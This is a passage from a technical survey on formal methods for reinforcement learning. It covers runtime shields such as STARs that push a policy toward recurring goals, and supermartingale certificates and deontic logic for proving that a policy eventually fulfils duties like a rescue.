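These findings matter for shields because a winning region contains every state from which the system can satisfy the implication, even if it can do so only by defeating an assumption. A shield built from a flawed specification might therefore let the robot drive somewhere from which no rescue is possible. The pump can't defeat the methane assumption, because nothing it does can keep the methane from clearing. But the submarine can defeat the assumptions in the Seaquest specification as printed. Under one assumption, the faster loss of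 oxygen never stops once it has begun. Under another, it is off at the step after any step at the surface. If the submarine surfaces after the faster loss has begun, the environment can't satisfy both, and the submarine no longer has to rescue any diver. This is probably a slip in writing down that the faster loss never begins at the surface, but it wouldn't show up in the checker's results or the success figure before the submarine surfaced.

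## A factory robot: a filter that makes the goal happen

The shields that Georgescu and colleagues built keep divers within reach, but the submarine may still ignore them forever. *Follow the STARs*, by Ashwani Anand, Satya Prakash Nayak, Ritam Raha and Anne-Kathrin Schmuck, presents a shield that also pushes an agent towards its goal. The shield is called STARs, short for Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields, and an engineer adds it to a policy after training. At each step, the policy gives each action a probability, and the shield shifts some of this probability towards actions that bring the goal closer. The longer the agent has neglected the goal, the more probability the shield shifts.

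The main test case is a simulated factory robot that has learned to collect rewards in one part of a grid. The shield makes the robot keep returning to certain cells elsewhere. This requirement is a recurrence property, like the standing duty to get people out of the water.

### Strategy templates

The shield needs to know which actions count as progress. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, had already found a compact way to record this. Ordinary synthesis produces a single winning strategy. Their program instead produces a strategy template, which describes infinitely many winning strategies using three kinds of rule:

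- **Unsafe actions.** The agent must never take them. Driving into the ditch is an example.
- **Co-live actions.** The agent may take them only finitely often. If the robot has to end up parked on the north bank for good, crossing to the south bank is co-live.
- **Live groups.** If the agent is infinitely often in a state where an action from the group is available, it must take actions from the group infinitely often.

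The program finds the live groups by working backwards from the goal. On the nine-cell map from the discussion of shields, one group is the three moves into the rescue cell. Another is the five moves that take the robot from two moves away to one. The depot and the customer don't need a group, because every move from there brings the robot closer.

A robot that drives back and forth between the depot and the customer keeps passing the middle cell of the top row, where a move from the second group is available. If it never takes such a move, it breaks the rule for that group. A robot that obeys both rules keeps getting within one move of the person, so it must eventually make the last move too. The template contains the information about progress that the winning region lacks.

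In the worst case, computing a template takes no longer than the standard method of solving the game. But live groups don't capture every winning strategy. Suppose that whenever someone falls in, the robot can either go itself or call a lifeguard, who may or may not respond. A robot that calls first, and goes itself only if the lifeguard doesn't respond, makes sure everyone gets out. But if the lifeguard always responds, the robot never goes itself and so breaks the rule for the live group. A shield that enforces the template would eventually make the robot go even when it isn't needed. This example adapts a counterexample from Anand and colleagues.

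### Shifting the probabilities

The shield keeps a counter for each live group. The counter goes up by one whenever the agent could take an action from the group but takes one outside it, and resets to zero when the agent takes an action from the group. The shield also counts how many times the agent has taken each co-live action.

Let μ(a) be the probability with which the policy would choose action a. The shield first gives each action a weight:

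- w(a) = 0 if a is unsafe
- w(a) = μ(a) − γ · (number of times the agent has taken a) if a is co-live
- w(a) = μ(a) + γ · (the group's counter) if a belongs to a live group
- w(a) = μ(a) otherwise

Here γ is the enforcement parameter, not a discount factor. It sets how strongly the shield reacts to neglect. The shield sets negative weights to zero and divides all weights by their sum, so that they are probabilities again. It then removes every action whose probability is at or below a cut-off θ and rescales the remaining probabilities.

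Suppose that each time the robot returns to the depot, its policy starts another delivery with probability 0.95 and heads for the stranded person with probability 0.05. Heading for the person is the only action in its live group, and a robot that heads for them always gets there. Let γ and θ both be 0.1. After c neglected visits to the depot, the weights are 0.95 for delivering and 0.05 + 0.1c for the person, so before the cut-off the robot heads for the person with probability

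(0.05 + 0.1c) / (1 + 0.1c).

| Neglected visits so far | Weight for the person | Weight for delivering | Chance of heading for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 14% |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 37% |
| 9 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 52.5% |
| 50 | 5.05 | 0.95 | 84% |
| 84 | 8.45 | 0.95 | 90% |
| 85 | 8.55 | 0.95 | 100% |

After 85 neglected visits, the probability of delivering is 0.95/9.5 = 0.1. This is no longer above the cut-off, so the shield removes that option and the robot has to go.

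The robot will almost certainly have gone long before then. About half the time it sets off within the first four visits, and the chance that it is still delivering after ten is about 2%. On average, it makes about four deliveries first. Without the shield, the average would be 19, and the robot would have about a 1.2% chance of making more than 85. It would still set off eventually with probability 1, so the shield mainly makes it set off sooner and adds a firm limit. The shield makes a bigger difference for a policy that would otherwise always deliver, because it makes the robot go after at most 90 neglected visits.

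The first row of the table shows that the cut-off can make the shield block the action it is meant to encourage. The policy has a 5% chance of heading for the person, which is below θ, so the shield removes that action on the first visit. This hardly matters with γ = 0.1, but with γ = 0.001 the shield would block the action on each of the first 56 visits. An unshielded robot would have about a 94% chance of heading for the person at least once in that time. A designer who chooses gentle enforcement therefore also needs a low cut-off.

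### A deadline counted in visits

Together, γ and θ create a deadline for the rescue, even though nobody in this example has set one. *Follow the STARs* gives a general bound on a live group's counter, which is the larger of (1/θ − 1)/γ and 1. This bound holds for any policy, and it is 90 when γ = θ = 0.1 and 999,000 when γ = θ = 0.001.

The bound counts visits rather than minutes, so the same settings can mean very different waits. If a delivery takes four moves, 85 deliveries take 340 moves, but if it takes an hour, the person may have to wait three and a half days. The bound also grows quickly with distance. On the nine-cell map, the robot may neglect the second live group 90 times before it has to move closer. It may then turn away from the person, and it can do that 90 times too. In the worst case, it makes 91 × 91 = 8,281 visits to cells two moves away before the rescue. Such a run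 is extraordinarily unlikely, so a typical rescue comes much earlier than the guaranteed deadline.

The cut-off makes the deadline firm. Without it, the chance of another delivery would shrink after every neglected visit but never reach zero. In this example, the rescue would happen with probability 1, but not by any particular visit. A filter that only blocks moves can't achieve this, as the discussion of filters showed. A designer who wants an eventual duty and is content with probability 1 could therefore set the cut-off θ to zero. However, the proof that the shield forces the rescue on every run relies on θ being positive.

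Deadlines like this also arise outside STARs. Horn, Thomas and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Strategy Synthesis for Request-Response Games*, study requirements of the form G(q → F p), such as the standing duty to rescue. They note that if a strategy with s memory states wins on a graph with n states, no request waits longer than n × s steps. If a request waited longer, some combination of graph state and memory state would occur twice during the wait. The opponent could then repeat its moves between the two occurrences forever, leaving the request unanswered. But a winning strategy has to answer every request, whatever the opponent does.

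A controller with finite memory that is certain to win such a game therefore always has a deadline, even if nobody wrote one down, though it may be very long. For k different kinds of request, the standard construction uses k · 2ᵏ⁺¹ memory states. On a graph with 100 states, this gives a bound of 1,600 steps for Anna and Ben (k = 2), but about two million for ten people (k = 10). Horn and colleagues also report games in which every winning strategy sometimes needs exponentially long waits.

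There are two ways to avoid a deadline. A robot could make each person wait longer than the last, but this would require unlimited memory. Or its success could depend on chance, as with a winch that works one time in ten and could in principle fail forever. STARs can handle this second case with the templates for games of chance from *Strategy Templates for Almost-Sure and Positive Winning of Stochastic Parity Games* (2024). The shield then limits how often the robot can pass up a chance to try the winch, but not how many attempts fail.

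### What the theorems guarantee

The correctness theorem in *Follow the STARs* guarantees that the shielded policy follows the template for any positive γ and θ, and therefore fulfils the specification from anywhere in the winning region. It does so on every run if the template treats chance as an opponent, and with probability 1 otherwise. The theorem covers all omega-regular properties.

The designer may also change γ while the robot is running, for instance to send it urgently to a charging station when its battery is low. But the theorem assumes a fixed γ, and careless changes can undo the guarantee. If an operator in the depot example starts with γ at 0.1 and halves it after every neglected visit, the chance of heading for the person never rises above the cut-off, so the robot never goes.

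A safety shield interferes minimally if it steps in only when a violation would otherwise become possible. This standard doesn't work for liveness, because no particular delivery makes the rescue impossible. Anand, Nayak, Raha and Schmuck therefore prove two other results:

- For any length l and any ε > 0, there are settings of γ and θ for which the shield lowers the probability of each history of length l by less than ε, provided that the history can still be continued so as to fulfil the specification.
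- If the template contains only live groups, there are settings for which the average difference between the original and the shielded action probabilities is as small as the designer likes.

These results show that the shield can be gentle, but not that a gentle shield brings about a timely rescue. Smaller settings make the deadline later.

Two further theorems concern policies trained to maximise a reward. If the reward is discounted and every state is in the winning region, suitable settings keep the shielded policy's reward within any chosen ε of the original policy's. In the proof, discounting makes rewards after some step B negligible, so the shield only has to leave the first B steps almost unchanged.

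For a long-run average reward, the robot must also be able to get from any state to any other. Suppose it could reach the person only by going down a slope that it can't climb again. It could then make no more deliveries after the rescue, and its average reward would drop to zero however long it waited before going. If the robot can always get back to work, gentle settings make the interruptions rare enough that they barely reduce its average reward. This theorem covers goals of the form "infinitely often". For more complex specifications, the environment must meet a further condition, which roughly ensures that the robot can always make up for a visit to a bad state by reaching a good one.

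### Under discounting, a late rescue is almost free

The slope doesn't violate the condition for discounted rewards, because the robot can go down it very late. With a discount factor of 0.99, endless deliveries on the nine-cell map were worth about 25.1. Giving up deliveries for good after 1,000 moves lowers that value by only about 0.001.

The effect is similar when the robot can return. Going past the person first lowers its discounted reward by 0.99, but the same detour after 1,000 moves lowers it by about 0.00004. *Follow the STARs* points out that a designer can therefore set γ very low at the start and raise it later to get nearly the full reward while still fulfilling the specification. Anand, Nayak, Raha and Schmuck consider this an advantage of changing γ at run time. They also say this is why they tested only average rewards, since discounted rewards make the shield's task too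 easy.

This is a reasonable tradeoff for a factory robot that has to visit a cell now and then. It is much less attractive for the stranded person, because the reward doesn't include the time they spend in the water. The theorem compares the robot's reward with and without the shield, so a shield can score almost perfectly by making the person wait. Anyone who uses it for a rescue should choose γ and θ by calculating how long a wait those values allow, and only then check how much they reduce deliveries.

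### Tests on 383 grids and a lunar lander

The factory tests used 383 randomly generated grids with 5 to 13 cells on each side and walls between some cells. In 194 of them, the cells the robot had to keep visiting were close to the rewards, and in the other 189 they were far away. For each grid, a program first found a policy that maximised the average reward and ignored the required visits. The robot then followed this policy with a shield for 100,000 steps.

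The baseline was a naive method that makes the policy more random. If the robot can get from every cell to every other and takes each available action with positive probability, it visits every cell infinitely often with probability 1, so it fulfils the specification without a shield. But it reaches the required cells only by wandering, which takes a long time and earns no reward on the way.

At a similar average reward, the robot with STARs visited the required cells much more often than the naive robot. Making the naive robot more random didn't help much, because it then wandered more everywhere. With STARs, a higher γ led to more visits and a lower reward, and the trade-off was steeper when the cells were far from the rewards. In the simulation, a user can draw new walls or add cells to visit while the robot is running, and the program updates the template.

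This is good evidence that guiding the robot works better than adding noise, and that γ controls the trade-off as intended. But the naive method is a weak baseline. A stronger one would be a timer that sends the robot to the nearest required cell by the shortest route every k steps, which would also make the deadline explicit. The experiments don't show whether STARs would outperform it.

They don't include rival shields either, because Anand, Nayak, Raha and Schmuck couldn't get access to the two closest tools. One is by Avni, Bloem and colleagues, who in 2019 proposed shields that balance following the controller's choices against other goals, including liveness. A shield incurs a penalty each time it overrules the controller, and a program finds the best balance. In one test, a trained traffic-light controller got stuck and left a main road on red, and the shield got traffic moving again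 with only 20 interventions. The designer has to fix the balance before the system runs, whereas STARs allows changes to γ at any time.

The other test of STARs used Lunar Lander, a standard simulation in which an agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. The original policy landed safely, but not necessarily on the landing pad. A safety shield can prevent crashes but can't make the craft land on the pad, so the task is a natural test for a liveness shield. The 2025 version of *Follow the STARs* includes recordings of the result but no success rates, so it shows that the method can be applied to such a task but not how reliably it works. The paper also appeared at the AAMAS conference in May 2026.

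### What the shield has to know

The shield needs a correct graph of which actions can lead to which states, but it doesn't need the probabilities. Such a graph is easy to build for a grid. A lander moves through continuous space, so the engineers divided that space into a grid of cells, and the guarantee holds for the real lander only as far as this grid represents it correctly. Safety requires the graph to include every transition that might happen, and liveness requires it to show no progress that the lander can't make. *Follow the STARs* leaves it to future work to build abstractions that meet both requirements.

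The agent must also start in the winning region. If the robot is already in the ditch, shifting its probabilities won't get it out. The same applies when a designer adds a duty during operation, because the robot must then be in a state from which it can fulfil all its duties together. Combining templates can also cause conflicts, for instance if one duty requires an action that another allows only finitely often. The program then has to recompute the templates, and it may fail to find a solution even though one exists. This didn't happen in any of the 1,400 benchmark games on which Anand and colleagues tested the method.

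### Related designs from 2026

Other researchers have since used chance to combine duties. *Decoupled Planning for Multiple Omega-Regular Objectives* (2026) considers agents with a separately designed policy for each goal and a scheduler that decides which policy controls the next step. Suppose the customer is at one end of a long corridor and the stranded person is at the other. If the delivery policy and the rescue policy alternate steps, the robot moves back and forth forever. Giving each policy ten steps at a time fails in the same way if the corridor is long enough. The paper proves that every deterministic scheduler fails for some pair of compatible goals, and proposes a fair random scheduler instead. In the corridor, such a scheduler will almost surely eventually give one policy enough consecutive steps to reach its end, and later do the same for the other.

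*Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) deals with assumptions that no finite record can refute, such as "the bridge is clear infinitely often". Suppose two bridges lead to different people, and one is blocked for good. Under an ordinary GR(1) specification, the false assumption releases the robot from all its rescues, including those it could still make. Krishna, Mallik and Suman want the robot to fulfil as many duties as it can.

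Their program computes a strategy in advance for each set of assumptions that might hold. None of these strategies prevents the environment from fulfilling its assumptions, so the robot can't avoid its duties by parking on the bridge. While the robot runs, a monitor for each assumption rates from 0 to 1 how likely that assumption is to hold. At each step, the robot picks a strategy at random, with probabilities that depend on these ratings.

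Krishna and colleagues prove that the robot almost surely settles on the best strategy for the assumptions that really hold. The robot's behaviour must not affect which assumptions hold, as long as it leaves the environment able to fulfil them. The time between one clearing of a bridge and the next must also have a limit, though the robot needn't know it. An appendix extends the result for the monitors to gaps that grow more slowly than exponentially. In their tests, the robot settled within a few hundred steps, although the worst case is exponential. The monitor's verdict is never final, so the robot can start using a bridge again if it clears after a long time.

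## Proving that a finished policy will eventually rescue

A shield like STARs makes a robot do its duty while the robot is running. An engineer with a finished policy may instead want to know beforehand whether it will rescue the person without a shield. Tests can mislead the engineer in both directions. The rescue may still come after a million simulated steps without one, and a robot that makes the rescue in every test might still fail to make it in the next run. A policy that abandons the person in one run out of 100 has about a 37% chance of passing 100 tests in a row. After 3,000 successes without a failure, the engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%, but no number of successes can prove that it is zero.

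An engineer who has a model of the environment can prove that the policy will eventually rescue, instead of waiting to see whether it does. At least part of the model has to come from outside knowledge, because experience alone can't rule out very rare transitions.

### Checking a finite model

An MDP leaves the choice of action open. A policy settles that choice, and what remains is a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability for each possible next state. (If the policy remembers part of the history, the state has to include its memory.)

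A group of states is closed if the robot can get from any state in it to any other but can never leave the group. In a finite chain, with probability 1, the robot eventually enters a closed group and then visits every state in it infinitely often. The standing duty GF ¬w therefore holds with probability 1 if and only if every closed group the robot can reach contains a state with nobody in the water.

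Here are two policies for a small model of the river. The numbers are the probabilities of the next state.

| State | Someone in the water? | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | no | Clear 0.9, Delivering 0.1 | same |
| Delivering | yes | Delivering 0.5, Bridge 0.5 | same |
| Bridge | yes | Bank 0.8, Delivering 0.2 | Bank 0.79, Delivering 0.2, Ditch 0.01 |
| Bank | yes | Clear 0.9, Bank 0.1 | same |
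| Ditch | yes | never reached | Ditch 1 |

Under the first policy, the first four states form the only closed group that the robot can reach. This group contains Clear, so the policy passes. Under the second policy, the robot cuts a corner after the bridge and occasionally drives into the ditch. The first four states are then no longer closed, and the only closed group is the ditch, where someone is in the water forever. This policy fails, and its chance of fulfilling the standing duty is zero, because people keep falling in and the robot eventually gets stuck while someone needs it.

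The engineer finds the chance of a single rescue by solving a set of equations, as Makarova and Abbas (2025) explain in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The chance is 1 in states where the goal is certain and 0 in states from which the robot can't reach it. In every other state, it is the average of the chances in the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. Under the second policy, a robot that is delivering when someone falls in has a 0.79/0.8 = 98.75% chance of rescuing them. An engineer who watched 50 rescue attempts would have about a 53% chance of seeing no failures.

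Computers can prove this for fairly large models. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) used the model checker Storm on a model with 50,000 states and over three million transitions, in which a cart balances a pole. Checking the best policy took 21 to 25 seconds per formula in the cases they list. Some of these formulas had no deadline, such as whether the cart eventually reaches one end of the track.

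A finite model has to list every state, but real positions and speeds are continuous. With infinitely many states, the robot could keep drifting farther away and never settle into a closed group of states.

### A quantity that keeps falling

For such environments, an engineer can look for a ranking supermartingale. This is a function V that assigns each state a number, never negative, whose expected value falls by at least a fixed amount ε at every step until the rescue:

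E[V(next state)] ≤ V(current state) − ε.

If such a function exists, the rescue happens almost surely, and the expected number of steps is at most V(start)/ε.

Suppose the robot starts 10 steps away from the person. Because of a strong wind, each move takes it one step closer with probability 0.7 and one step farther away with probability 0.3. Let V be the distance. The expected value of V falls by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per step, so the robot rescues the person with probability 1 and takes at most 10/0.4 = 25 steps on average.

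Each step before the rescue reduces the expected distance by at least 0.4. The distance starts at 10 and can't become negative, so the expected number of steps before the rescue is at most 10/0.4 = 25. This number would be infinite if the robot had any chance of never making the rescue, so the rescue happens with probability 1.

The proof covers infinitely long runs, but the engineer only has to check one step ahead from each state. The proof also limits how often long waits can occur. Since runs take at most 25 steps on average, at most one in ten can take 250 steps or more.

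### Safety needs only a barrier

An engineer can prove safety with a barrier certificate, a non-negative function that is at least 1 in every unsafe state and whose expected value never rises before the robot reaches such a state. The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the function's value at the start. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate and Ichtchenko, 2026) gives this as a standard result.

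Suppose a ditch lies behind the robot, 20 steps from the person. If x is the robot's distance from the person, the function (3/7)²⁰⁻ˣ is a barrier certificate. It equals 1 at the ditch, and its expected value stays the same at every step, since 0.7 × 3/7 + 0.3 × 7/3 = 1. Its starting value is (3/7)¹⁰, so the robot has at most about a 0.02% chance of ever driving into the ditch.

A robot that parks 10 steps from the person also satisfies the barrier condition, because the function's value never changes. It fails the ranking condition, because a ranking supermartingale must decrease on average. A barrier certificate therefore can't show that a robot will ever rescue the person.

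### Almost sure, but with an infinite average wait

Ranking supermartingales prove more than an eventual duty requires. Suppose the wind is so strong that each move is equally likely to bring the robot closer to the person or take it farther away, and the river bank has no end. The expected distance no longer falls, but the robot still reaches the person with probability 1. If it starts 10 steps away, the chance that it reaches the person before it is N steps away is 1 − 10/N, which approaches 1 as N grows.

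However, reaching one of these two points takes 10 × (N − 10) steps on average, which grows without limit as N increases. The average wait for the rescue is therefore infinite. In about 8% of runs the person is still in the water after 10,000 steps, and in about 0.8% after a million. No ranking supermartingale exists for this robot, because one would imply a finite average wait.

If the bank has an end, the average wait is finite. For example, it is 19,900 steps if the robot always turns round 1,000 steps from the person. In any finite chain, a rescue that happens almost surely has a finite average wait.

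A weaker condition, which Abate and Ichtchenko build on, can certify the walk on the endless bank. It requires one quantity that never rises on average and a second, a whole number, that has some chance of falling at every step. Wherever the first stays below a given level, the second must have an upper limit, and its chance of falling must have a positive minimum. Here the distance can serve as both. Because it never rises on average and can't be negative, it almost surely stays below some level throughout the run. A limited number of decreases in a row would then complete the rescue, and the robot has endless chances to achieve them.

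For a real rescue, a designer would probably want the stricter proof anyway, because it also limits the average wait.

### Learning a certificate together with a policy

Distance works as a certificate in a simple example, but for most robots nobody can guess a suitable function. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, therefore trained neural networks to find one. Their certificate, a reach-avoid supermartingale, combines a ranking supermartingale with a barrier. It proves that the robot reaches a target without first entering an unsafe region, with probability at least p and no deadline. The function V must meet four conditions:

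- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 at the start.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, the expected value of V falls by at least some ε > 0 per step wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p).

For p = 0.9, V must rise to at least 10 before the robot can enter the ditch. V is non-negative, starts at 1 or less and never rises on average, so it reaches 10 with probability at most 0.1. Because V falls by ε on average at each step, the robot can't wander forever without reaching either the person or the ditch, so it reaches the person with probability at least 0.9.

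In the windy example, V(x) = 0.09x + 9 × (3/7)²⁰⁻ˣ meets these conditions. It is about 0.9 at the start and 10.8 at the ditch, and its expected value falls by 0.036 per step. The first term comes from the ranking supermartingale and the second from the barrier.

Žikelić and colleagues use one network for the policy and another for V, and train them in a loop:

1. They first train the policy with PPO, rewarding it for being in the target and penalising it for being in the unsafe region.
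2. The learning program adjusts both networks so that V comes closer to meeting the conditions.
3. A verifier lays a grid over the state space and checks the fall of V at the grid points. It demands an extra margin there, large enough to cover everything that can happen between the points.
4. If a check fails, the points where it failed become training data, the grid becomes finer, and the loop starts again. It ends with a proof or after three hours.

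They tested this on a two-dimensional system, a pendulum that the policy must keep upright, and a task with two obstacles to avoid, all with random disturbances. The table shows the highest success probability that the verifier could prove. The first method trains an ordinary ranking supermartingale and accounts for safety only afterwards. In the last two columns, the policy had 20 rounds of PPO training instead of 100.

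| Task | Ranking first, safety afterwards | Reach-avoid certificate | Briefly trained policy, left unchanged | Same policy, with changes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional system | 83.4% | 93.3% | none | 96.7% |
| Pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% | none | none |
| Two obstacles | none | 90.4% | none | 80.9% |

These percentages are lower limits, so the policies may do better. When the verifier was not allowed to change a briefly trained policy, it never found a proof. The search could have missed a certificate, so this doesn't show that those policies would fail. In practice, though, an engineer may have to let the method change a finished policy to prove anything about it. The method also requires a known formula for the environment's behaviour, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

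### Certificates for duties that keep recurring

A reach-avoid certificate covers only one rescue. To cover the standing duty, a certificate has to let V rise again when the next person falls in. *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) introduced the first certificates of this kind that work for all omega-regular properties.

Their method translates the property into an automaton with one or more pairs of sets (A, B). A trace satisfies a pair if it visits A only finitely often or B infinitely often. The certificate for a pair is a non-negative function V whose expected value must fall by at least ε in states that are in A but not in B, may rise by up to a constant M in B, and must not rise anywhere else. A run that kept visiting A but stopped visiting B would push V below zero on average, which is impossible because V is non-negative.

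For the standing duty, A contains all states and B contains the states with nobody in the water. Suppose people fall in one at a time, never more than 20 steps from the robot, and the wind is as in the first example. Let V be the distance to the person in the water, or zero if there is nobody. V decreases by 0.4 per step on average during a rescue and increases by at most 20 when someone falls in, so the robot almost surely keeps rescuing people forever.

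To find such a function automatically, an engineer chooses its general form, such as a straight line for each state of the automaton, and a solver computes the coefficients. The solver can compute the controller's settings at the same time. It also searches for a set of states that contains the start and that the robot never leaves, so that V only has to work within that set. In one example by Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, a quantity starts at 100 and has to settle between −1 and 1 without first falling below −1. A controller that halves the quantity at every step achieves this despite small random disturbances, and V equals the quantity plus 1 until the quantity enters the target range.

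*Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) and *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) later extended this approach to cases where success isn't almost sure, providing lower bounds on its probability.

Abate and Ichtchenko then considered policies that satisfy a property almost surely but have no certificate of the 2024 kind, such as the robot's policy on the endless bank. They proved that if a system has countably many states and satisfies an omega-regular property almost surely, a certificate of their new kind exists. If the probability is below one, certificates can come arbitrarily close to it.

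The main example is a gambler who bets a dollar at a time, using a fair coin when out of debt and a coin slightly biased against the gambler when in debt. The gambler almost surely ends up in debt for good, even though a gambler in profit takes infinitely long on average to first fall into debt. The proof has two parts. First, from anywhere in debt, the chance of ever getting out is below some fixed number less than 1. Second, a gambler who does get out almost surely falls back in, which gives another chance of never getting out. A certificate for each part is easier to find than one for the whole property. The theorem guarantees only that certificates exist, and finding them can still be hard.

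### Reusing what reinforcement learning already computes

Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate a value function, the expected discounted reward from each state under the current policy. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that this function can serve as a certificate if the reward is suitable.

Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 at every step when the water is empty. While someone is in the water, each step brings the next reward closer, so discounting reduces it less and the expected value rises. The certificate is the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), minus the value function. It is never negative, and it falls on average at each step until the rescue. If the average wait is at most 25 steps from every state and γ = 0.99, the average fall is at least 0.01 × 0.99²⁴, or about 0.008 per step. Discounting caused trouble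 when it influenced which policy the robot learned, but here the policy is fixed and the certificate depends on discounting.

Abate, Contro and colleagues tested this on a 20 × 20 maze with a slippery floor, where the robot moves as intended only two thirds of the time. For each of eight specifications, including F b and GF b, they used one policy that fulfils it almost surely and one that doesn't. They obtained valid certificates for all the policies that fulfil their specifications and for none of the others. The model checker PRISM confirmed these results. For F b, for example, the failing policy had a 17.6% chance of success.

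These tests confirm the theorem but don't yet show a practical advantage, since the model checker can already handle a maze of this size. The tests also used exact value functions. A neural network would only approximate the value function, so the result might not be a valid certificate. If it does meet the conditions, though, the proof is valid however inaccurate the training was. Abate, Contro and colleagues leave tests with neural networks to future work, and report that no existing method learns certificates for omega-regular properties from data.

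### What the robot ought to do

These methods prove what a policy will do. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also describe what an agent ought to do, using a deontic logic called Expected Act Utilitarianism. It includes a probabilistic temporal logic with formulas such as P≥0.9[F rescued], which means "the person is eventually rescued with probability at least 0.9". In this logic, an agent ought to make the formula true if every policy with the highest expected reward makes it true.

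The logic can therefore express a duty without a deadline. With the probability threshold set to 1, it can also express the standing duty as P≥1[G P≥1[F ¬w]], meaning that a later rescue is almost sure from every state the robot might reach. It also handles contrary-to-duty obligations, because a program can work out what the best policy does after a violation. In one test, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas had a drone slip off its route and verified that it then ought to return to its starting point with probability at least 0.6.

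To check a duty, their program computes the best policy, deletes all other actions from the model, and passes what remains to the model checker. The result depends entirely on the reward. On the nine-cell map, a robot that earns rewards only for deliveries has a single best route, which never passes the person. Under the logic, this robot ought to leave the person in the water forever. This is absurd as a moral verdict but useful for testing the reward. A designer can list the duties the robot should have and use the program to check for each one. If a duty is missing, maximising this reward won't fulfil it.

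Shea-Blymyer and Abbas then revise the policy but not the reward. Their drone should reach a hospital quickly but avoid a playground with probability at least 0.75. When that probability is below 0.75, the program changes the policy in the direction that raises the probability fastest. Otherwise, it changes the policy in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. The expected reward fell from 142 to almost 120, whereas a method that always followed the average of the two directions ended below 110. But avoiding a playground is a safety property, and they leave revising policies for other kinds of duty to future work.

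A year later, Makarova and Abbas presented a method for "eventually" duties. It starts from a policy that fulfils the duty with the required probability and looks for changes that increase the reward. It accepts a new action in a state only if the robot would still reach the goal with the required probability by taking that action and then following the old policy. They tested the method on two very small models. In one test with six states, the final policy fulfilled the duty but didn't earn the highest possible reward. Occasionally choosing actions at random helped the method find better policies.

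Makarova and Abbas prove that, without random choices, every intermediate policy still fulfils the duty, but the proof as printed seems to have a gap. Suppose the robot is on the bank, where it can rescue the person or drive to the depot, and from the depot it can only drive back. The old policy makes the rescue. Driving to the depot passes the test because the old policy would then return to the bank and rescue the person. If driving around earns more than the rescue, the method adopts the new action. But the new policy takes this action every time the robot is on the bank, so the robot drives back and forth forever. An engineer can catch this by checking the whole revised policy before accepting it, since the bank and the depot now form a closed group of states in which the rescue never happens.
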